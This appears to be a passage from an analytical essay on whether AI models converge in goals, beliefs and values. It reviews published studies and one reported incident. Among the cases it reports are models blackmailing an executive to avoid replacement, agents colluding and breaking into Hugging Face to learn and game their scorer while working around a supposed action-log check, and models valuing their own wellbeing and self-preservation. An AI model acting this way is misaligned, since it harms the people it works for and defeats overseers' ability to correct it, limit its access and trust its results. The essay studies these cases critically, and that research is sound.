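The decline also depends heavily on one judge, GPT-4o. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 88.16 per cent of the final model's answers. They take this to mean that those answers were easier to classify, but GPT-4o counted only 11.84 per cent of them, so a judge that counted none would have agreed with it just as often. The same is true of the first copy, where GPT-4o counted 25 per cent and the judges agreed on 75 per cent. In both cases, the average gap between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had scored every answer zero. If it did,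 Gemini's scores show no decline.

Another possible problem is that the researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If later copies of the model reasoned longer before settling on a plan, more of their answers would have hit the limit before stating a plan for the judge to see. The study did not measure the model's final goals at any stage. A lower rate could mean either that the model reasons less about self-preservation or that it expresses such reasoning less often.

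### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In a better-known experiment, "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic let 16 models from several developers act as assistants in simulated companies. In the most famous scenario, a model with access to company email learns that another model will soon replace it, and that the man responsible for the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, the company's own Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

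Lynch and colleagues varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal the prompt had assigned. Models rarely or never caused harm when neither condition was present, but either one alone was sometimes enough. The Jerusalem Post notes that the harmful behaviour appeared in several providers' models when the same conditions were present and there was no clear ethical option.

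In one version of the experiment, the replacement had the same goal as the model it replaced, so the change would not have set that goal back, yet some models still resorted to blackmail. Unless they misunderstood the situation, these models were not preserving themselves as a means to their assigned goal. They might have valued survival for its own sake, or they might have been acting out familiar stories about machines that resist being shut down. The experiment assigned goals but did not measure final values, so it can't show which explanation is right.

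In the follow-up, Anthropic considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour came from the model's initial training on text and later training had failed to remove it. It now thinks the second explanation is largely right. Most of its safety training at the time used ordinary chat, with no examples of tool use. When researchers ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly.

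They then tried to train the behaviour away. Training on examples of a model behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

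This shows that text can change how a model behaves under threat. It doesn't show that stories about rebellious machines caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without acting on the original cause. Silicon Canals also points out that Anthropic did not isolate science fiction as the cause.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test, although Silicon Canals reports a rate just above zero for Sonnet 4.5. Staying in operation would have been as useful for these models' assigned goals as it was for Opus 4's. Their refusal to use blackmail illustrates Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue. It also shows that greater ability doesn't automatically bring the behaviour back.

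But the scenarios have been public since 2025, and a model may have learned to behave well in them but not elsewhere. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of ethical reasoning in language models, repeated two of them. The models clearly refused to steal company secrets, and in the blackmail scenario they mostly refused or hedged. The study concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic's results support this. Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios resembling the test and almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

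### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research groups published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives the most detailed account of the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

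OpenAI had told each agent to break into a test program using one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that their main motive was apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score without doing the task as instructed.

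METR's investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

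This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because agents assigned to break into different programs sought the same means. Their broader interest in infrastructure and credentials comes closest to Bostrom's idea of acquiring resources. But the agents' assigned goals were very similar, since they were all taking the same kind of test and expected the same scorer to mark it. Learning how that scorer works would be useless to an agent that wanted paperclips or vaccines, so the incident is weak evidence about agents with widely different goals.

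The agents' final goals are unknown, and some of what they did is hard to explain if each cared only about passing its own test. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but could give the others useful information. One had a large budget left but believed it had already spoiled its chances. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

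On Bostrom's account, an agent can have reason to give up its own run only if doing so serves some other goal, which in this case was apparently the success of the other agents. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, which might explain the behaviour. METR did not investigate how it arose in training.

### Copies of one model

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model have the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and behave differently only because of chance and what they have read so far. If 700 copies reached the same decision and their decisions had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about two independent observations under the formula used for Galton's problem, and even that may be too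 many for a claim about what different agents have in common.

The agents also influenced one another. METR found that the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them reported an initial success. The 700 are also not a representative sample of the agents in the test. OpenAI had started tens of thousands, and those that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

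The agents' beliefs show that this kind of agreement can be misleading. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read the record of the agents' actions, but the agents thought it would do so and reject any result they had obtained by cheating. Many worked hard to get around this supposed check. The agents had inferred that it existed from a paper describing the test, and the claim spread on their message board as established fact.

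Running many copies of a model is a good way to estimate how often that model does something, but to learn whether different agents converge, we need models that differ in their goals and training. The 16 models in "Agentic Misalignment" are better evidence of convergence than 700 copies of one model, though they too learned from overlapping text and had similar training. Test incidents in 2026 also involved models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and METR mentions reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards.

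### Why the models behaved this way

Ambiguous instructions may explain many of the answers in InstrumentalEval, where some prompts invite a model to be devious. They are a poor explanation for the break-in, because the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness, and METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. But some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. A quarter of the 100 agents whose motives METR studied had joined at least partly because another agent assigned them work.

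A role learned from stories fits the blackmail better, especially when the replacement had the same goal. It seems less likely to explain days of research into how a test is marked, since science fiction rarely covers that subject.

The most natural explanation for the break-in is that the agents wanted to pass and saw the attack as a way to do it, and much of their written reasoning supports this. But METR found that agents often had no clear idea how getting into Hugging Face would help and only hoped to find something useful. They may have been exploring sensibly because they expected access to be valuable, or they may have been repeating a habit from training. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If this helped them earn rewards, training would have reinforced it, and an agent might do it again without working out whether it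 served its present goal.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough to tell which ones are. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to reproduce such incidents, search the training data for similar behaviour, and remove parts of that data to see what changes. If models trained without the earlier episodes of cheating didn't look for unauthorised ways to communicate, that would be good evidence that the behaviour is a learned habit.

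Researchers could also change whether a subgoal is useful. Suppose a model's only task is to free up the computer it runs on for someone else to use, so that shutting the model down completes the task. A model that seeks survival only as a means should accept the shutdown. If it resists, it may value survival for its own sake, or it may be imitating a story or acting out of habit. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the model's training and the setting as well as its task.

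## Shared representations and beliefs in AI models

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared the false belief that a scorer would read the record of their actions. They were nearly all copies of one model, but different models can also share a false belief. Models that always answer a question correctly must give the same answer, but agreement alone does not show that an answer is correct. Models may also organise information in similar ways internally and still answer differently. Evidence that models are becoming more alike can therefore be about their internal representations, their answers or whether those answers are true.

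### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input, such as a word or a photograph, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Researchers treat this list as a position in space, where inputs that the network handles similarly lie close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. A photograph of a dog and a written description of it are like two shadows of the same animal, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text might come to represent the dog in similar ways.

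Each network has its own coordinates, so comparing the numbers directly would be meaningless. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Suppose the three items that one model places closest to "dog" are "wolf", "cat" and "fox", while another model's three are "wolf", "cat" and "leash". They share two of the three, so their score for "dog" is 2/3. If N_A(*i*) is the set of *k* items closest to item *i* in model A, the overall score for *n* items is

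(1/*n*) × Σᵢ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

The researchers compared a vision model with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether the pictures that the vision model placed closest to a given picture matched the captions that the language model placed closest to its caption. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

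Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely. One proposed explanation is that few representations work well for many tasks, so models that can do all of them have less room to differ. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that models with different senses may never match completely, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

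### Neighbours and distances

Larger models can look more alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. Many similarity measures give unrelated networks a higher score when their representations have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

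To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They used many such shuffles to set a threshold τ that scores exceed by chance at most 5 per cent of the time. They then replaced each raw score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if *s* was below the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

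Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a standard measure that compares the arrangement of all the items, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Further tests showed that models matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart they were. For example, two models might both place "wolf" closest to "dog" and "cat" next, but "cat" might be twice as far from "dog" as "wolf" is in one model and five times as far in the other. They say their result "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

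*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour measure compares small groups of items and ignores distances, while the overall measures compare all the items and use distances. The paper therefore introduced an overall measure that ignores distances. It connected all the items in each model using the set of links with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two models shared. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable models generally shared more.

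They then reduced the credit for each shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two models. When a 10 per cent difference in length removed about 60 per cent of the credit, the models kept 39 per cent of their score for neighbours and 35 per cent for links. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the rule became stricter.

This is good evidence that models agree about relations much more than about distances, but weaker evidence that they share an overall structure. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the set. The new measure therefore partly repeats the old one, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between them.

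### Broad categories and fine detail

The models' agreement also depends on how many items they choose from. Among a thousand pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car, and both models will find it. Among millions, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

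*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that some of the fall is expected, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of a thousand. But the scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed stable as the set grew, so the fall reflects a real difference between learning from pictures and learning from text. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

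They also found that, among recent language models, better ones no longer matched vision models more closely. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes this partly to poor captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a test of general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with short Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written for the purpose. Scores on a mathematics test were not significantly related to similarity. Even with good captions, vision and language models shared only about three neighbours in ten, compared with about five in ten for two models of the same kind.

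### From representations to beliefs

Similar representations are weak evidence of shared beliefs. Two models could both place "penicillin" close to "infection" even if one predicts that penicillin cures infections and the other predicts that it causes them. The neighbour measure would not detect this difference.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a deeper difficulty, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a model has an internal state that usually occurs when a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never be mistaken. Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't help us decide, because that model may confuse dogs and horses in the same way. Landau and Keren argue that researchers need to study how the rest of the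 model uses such a state. Until they do, the evidence supports the claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures, but not that those structures correctly describe reality.

### Similar mistakes

Comparing answers avoids some of these difficulties, but correct answers reveal little about why models agree, since good models will often agree just by being right. Mistakes are more informative. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much more often two models agree than unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

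(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right, and each question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would choose the same option about 81 times. If they miss the same ten questions and choose the same wrong options, they agree on all 100 and the score is 1. If they miss the same ten but always choose different wrong options, they agree 90 times and the score is 0.46. If they miss different questions, they agree only 80 times and the score is slightly below zero. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

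Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two large collections of test questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

These results are evidence that models converge, but on answers that the test counts as false. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why agreement is a poor guide to truth. In its benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

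Shared mistakes can also mislead people who use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to judge written answers without an answer key. It marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, marked with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

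Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Under the formula used for Galton's problem, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, their errors are identical even though neither made a mistake.

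### Shared data and shared reality

Goel and colleagues may also have counted some correct answers as mistakes. If 3 per cent of a test's answer key is wrong, two models that answer every question correctly will both score 97 per cent and appear to share every error, when in fact they agree because both are right.

Shared training data is a more general explanation. Developers train language models on much of the same public text, so a common mistake can end up in all of them. The theorems about merging opinions also imply that learners with the same evidence will tend to agree, and misleading evidence can mislead them all. Comparing models from different developers doesn't remove this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although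 neither company had announced a connection between the two models.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that different models represent common words more similarly than they represent rare ones. They attribute the difference to a shortage of data about rare words. This fits the idea that more evidence brings models closer to a shared reality, but also the idea that models resemble each other most where their training text is most similar.

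The partial match between vision and language models is the best evidence that shared text isn't the whole explanation, because some of the vision models never saw any text. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so the match may partly reflect those choices. A better test would train equally able models on texts with no common sources. If they still gave the same true answers but no longer made the same mistakes, that would suggest the true answers agree because the models learned about the same world, while the shared mistakes came from shared text.

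### Knowing what people think is right

Language models also learn which acts people praise and condemn. A model that predicts these judgements well has accurate beliefs about people but, like a good con artist, may not share their values.

For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and write alternatives to each decision. Three people then labelled 264 possible decisions from six of the works as desirable or undesirable. All three agreed on 189 of these, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same label 79.4 per cent of the time. Its agreement rose to as much as 95.8 per cent when it was given a list of rules and asked whether each decision broke them. The fictional machines' own decisions matched human preferences only 21.2 per cent of the time.

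In one scenario, Bostrom's paperclip maker, Gemini rejected turning people into paperclips and approved of stopping to ask the AI's creators what they wanted. Sermanet and colleagues write that their data "appears to be challenging the reality of the orthogonality thesis". They argue that general intelligence naturally brings common sense, so an AI that badly misunderstands its instructions is unlikely to be broadly powerful.

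Even if an intelligent AI would not misunderstand its makers, its goals could still differ from theirs. Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker, for example, can understand exactly what its makers meant and still have the goal of making paperclips. His orthogonality thesis also allows for intelligent systems with good values, so Gemini would not be a counterexample even if its answers proved that it had good values.

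The same experiment shows that a model's answers are weak evidence of its values. When Sermanet and colleagues told the model without rules to reverse its understanding of good and bad, its agreement with people fell from 79.4 to 23.3 per cent, close to the 20.6 per cent that reversing every answer would have given. The model used nearly the same knowledge to produce the opposite labels. This doesn't show that it had bad values either, since it was following an instruction. Long lists of rules made its answers much harder to reverse, but checking whether an act breaks a written rule requires even less moral commitment than judging whether the act is good.

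To learn whether a model holds a norm, researchers would have to watch what it does when breaking the norm would help it and it believes nobody is checking. They could also test whether it follows the norm only because people approve of it. Suppose a model runs a shop in a simulated town where everyone thinks it is fine to cheat visitors, and the model predicts that nobody would object. If it starts to cheat, its earlier honesty probably depended on approval. If it stays honest, it has at least a stable habit of honesty, and perhaps a value.

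Even a model that passed such tests might be honest because of its training, so a challenge to the orthogonality thesis would need evidence about intelligence itself. Researchers could try to train equally capable models to pursue very different final goals, some of them harmful or pointless, in conditions where the models could do no damage. If every attempt failed, or succeeded only by making the model less capable, that would be evidence that high intelligence is hard to combine with such goals. If the attempts succeeded, the models could still predict human moral judgements equally well while pursuing different goals.

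## Shared values in AI models

Researchers have mostly studied AI models' values by having the models choose between options, a method borrowed from economics. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which an agent reports when asked, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from its choices. If models from different developers rank outcomes similarly, and more similarly as they become more capable, that would be the most direct evidence so far for value convergence.

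### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to compare 500 possible states of the world, two at a time. These ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which state it would prefer. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

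There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers concentrated on pairs whose order was still unclear. They then assigned each outcome a utility that varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of numbers predicts a model's choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

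More capable models had more consistent rankings. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time. A model that values the endings at 1 and 0, and the starting states only for where they lead, should value the starting states at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fit this pattern more closely. The fit was poor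 when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

This suggests that larger models can rank means by their likely results, which an agent must be able to do before it can act on a convergent subgoal. It doesn't show that models with different final values favour the same means. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but this preference was no stronger in larger models, most of which disliked coercive power. Larger models did give lower utilities to futures in which their strong preferences had flipped, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts, but this doesn't show that they would act to prevent those futures.

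### Why larger models look more alike

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine of the angle between the lists. If two models value three outcomes at (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1), their similarity is 1, because the values differ only in scale. If the second model's values are instead (0, 2, −2), the similarity is 0.5. Similarity increased substantially with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The researchers call this "utility convergence", and it is directly relevant to the claim that values converge as intelligence increases.

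The researchers suggest that the trend arises because the models learned from overlapping text, but they did not test this hypothesis. They compare the trend to the way models' internal representations grow more alike with scale.

Part of the increase could occur without any change in what the models value. Small models answer less consistently, which adds noise to their fitted utilities. Suppose the underlying utilities of two models have a correlation of ρ, and *r*_A and *r*_B are the shares of the variation in their measured utilities that isn't noise. The correlation that researchers observe will be about

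ρ × √(*r*_A × *r*_B)

If the true correlation between two models' utilities, ρ, is 0.9 and half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the observed correlation is 0.45. If only a tenth is noise, the observed correlation is 0.81, which makes the models look nearly twice as similar even though their values are no closer.

The significance of agreement between models also depends on which outcomes they compare. Almost everyone prefers a fall in world poverty to an asteroid impact, and a model that understands both descriptions will probably choose the same way. Larger models may therefore agree on such questions only because they understand the descriptions better. Models also show some agreement on disputed questions, which is more surprising. When Mazeika and colleagues measured models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals, most of the models clustered together, towards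 the political left.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny ranking people by nationality if asked directly. Few people would be reassured if every future model had these preferences.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

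If a model says it would like a kayak, it doesn't get one, so the answer has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers choices that did have consequences. They offered each model two tasks at a time. The model named the task it preferred on the first line of its answer and then had to start work on it.

One experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. People had asked 180 of them on Quora, and the researchers wrote the other 20 to prompt the kind of writing that models produce when they are free to write anything. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 models tended to avoid making ethical judgements and recommending products. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79. A model would typically choose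 its favourite category over its least favourite 97 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, the models chose among 180 professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. They tended to favour scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate, but the correlations between models were only about 0.5 to 0.6, and near zero or slightly negative for several pairs. Two random rankings of nine sectors would have a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in twenty, so the figure for any one pair is weak evidence that those two models agree. But 20 models form 190 pairs, and random rankings would give correlations that average about zero, so the models do share some preferences, though their agreement is far from complete.

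Models tended to resemble others of similar ability. Wang and colleagues suggest that some preferences may emerge with ability, or that strong and weak models may go through different kinds of training. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The models also resembled each other more in their writing than in their actions. Each model wrote 20 essays on topics of its choice. Another model labelled 84 per cent of the essays "contemplative", and memory was the most common theme. Given free time with a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

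### Whether a taste for tasks is a final value

Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task. Such a disposition may be a final value or only a means to something else.

It can be hard to tell whether models prefer something for its own sake or as a means to something else, as their apparent dislike of tedious work shows. Researchers offered models shorter and longer versions of the same task, and the models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. The models may dislike boredom. But sorting, unlike inventing metaphors, has a right answer, so a longer list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that learned in training to avoid mistakes would choose the shorter list as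 a means of doing well.

Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over a more comfortable one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and think training on human approval may have produced it. In that case, the avoidance might be a means of winning approval or a habit left over from training.

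Even if a model enjoys explaining concepts for its own sake, that is a value about its own activities. The paperclip maker and the vaccine maker could both enjoy crosswords and still disagree about how to use every ton of steel. Shared tastes in tasks are therefore evidence of convergence in only a small part of what models may want. To check whether a model values a task for its own sake, researchers could use the test that distinguishes a miser from a vaccine maker. They could see whether the model still picks its favourite kind of question when nobody will read the answer, or when picking it means giving up something else it values.

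### The same choice in a different context

If a model has final values, they should not depend much on whether it is writing a school essay or a news article. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same choices in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and no stated context. In one experiment the models compared 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, AI and world events.

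Models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between a model's rankings in two contexts. However, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for none of the regions in the news article, the Reddit post or the version without a context.

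The figure of 2.47 may be unreliable, because a ratio of utilities can change greatly when the denominator is close to zero. It also differs from the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives in *Utility Engineering*, which compares quantities rather than utilities. But the changes in rank don't depend on ratios, and Trhlik and colleagues found that context affected models' preferences about countries much more than rewording the question did.

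They conclude that preferences depend on the context as well as the model. The model may instead have stable values but choose what suits the document, as a speechwriter does for different clients. In either case, the similarity that Mazeika and colleagues found between models is more reliable for broad rankings, such as nuclear war being worse than losing a dollar, than for finer trade-offs, on which people also disagree.

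Preferences about countries give some direct evidence that models differ. An earlier audit found that GPT-4o-mini favoured richer countries in Europe, North America and elsewhere in the "Global North". Trhlik and colleagues found that models from Mistral, Qwen and Anthropic tended to favour countries outside the Global North on subjective questions, such as which country has better vibes.

### Offering a model what it prefers

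People usually work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do too. They fitted utilities for seven models in the usual way, and these predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other offered one it had ranked low. Three AI judges, who didn't see the promise, compared the resulting work.

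| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won | Significant results, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognise it, but the promise of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe how a model answers a certain kind of question and don't influence anything else it does. Another is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. A third is that the outcomes were too similar for the difference to matter, since in three of the four subject areas both would save lives and differed only in which people or animals were saved.

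One kind of consequence did affect the models' work. When success would fund something generally harmful, their work beat work with no promised outcome only 40.5 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that models share an aversion to harm. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the aversion is likely to have come from post-training.

### More of a good thing

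An agent that prefers *A* to *B* should normally still prefer *A* when *A* gets better. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. A ladder passed against one of those outcomes if the model's probability of choosing the ladder's version never fell as the versions improved.

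The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 per cent. Larger models didn't reliably do better. In the GPT-5.4 family without reasoning, the smallest model passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. Reasoning raised all three rates, by 17 to 33 percentage points.

The test is strict. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 per cent chance of a small fall, only about 61 per cent of ladders would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the closest steadily rising curve fitted the models' choices very well, so the models mostly responded in the right direction to improvements. The result is stronger evidence against treating a fitted utility function as an exact description of what a model wants than against the claim that the model wants anything.

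The models were most consistent about saving lives and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, models may appear to share values mainly on subjects where people agree.

### What models say and what they do

Models agree most when researchers ask them about their values. According to Wang and colleagues, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang et al., 2026) found that models were almost perfectly consistent with one another in the values they claimed, much more so than people. But the models' behaviour often departed significantly from those claims. The uniform answers may therefore reflect a shared belief about what a good assistant should say, which would be belief convergence. The gap between words and behaviour doesn't by itself show that the models' final values differ,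 because they might all depart from their stated values in the same way.

In a small experiment posted on an AI forum, an unfunded independent researcher used an invented case to try to keep models from repeating learned answers. The researcher told five models that they managed a mining company on another planet and asked whether it should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. The prompt presented this as a business proposal with no legal obstacles and told the models to reason from first principles. The researcher predicted that more capable models would more often reject the plan because of the aliens' interests.

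Each model had 20 attempts. The weakest model rejected the plan for that reason in 10 of them, and two more capable models did so in 14 and 16. In a second version, the author told the models that they would be shut down if they did not recommend the plan, and the same three models rejected it for that reason 10, 16 and 15 times. The most capable model refused to take part in all 40 of its attempts across the two versions.

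These numbers are too small to establish a trend. A gap as large as 10 versus 16 out of 20 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Only the author classified the answers, and some were ambiguous because they mixed moral reasons with practical ones, such as the risk that the aliens would resist. Although the aliens are fictional, the models were trained on a great deal of human writing that condemns slavery. The refusals are also more likely to come from safety training than from moral reasoning. The author acknowledges most of these limits and suggests repeating the test on a model that has had no safety training.

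### Intelligence, common text or common post-training

The similarity between models has three main explanations. Intelligence itself might lead to certain values, as the claim of value convergence requires. Models might absorb the same values from the same text. Or developers might train models to be the same kind of polite, helpful and harmless assistant. In most of these studies, ability increased along with the amount of training text and post-training, because newer and larger models usually get more of both.

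There is some evidence that a model can learn an orderly ranking of better and worse outcomes from text alone. Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. It passed their strict test only 10.1 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any model. But they read its exact probabilities, whereas they counted the other models' answers, and exact probabilities reveal tiny falls that counting hides. By the more forgiving measure, the base model's choices followed a rising curve as closely as those of nearly any other model.

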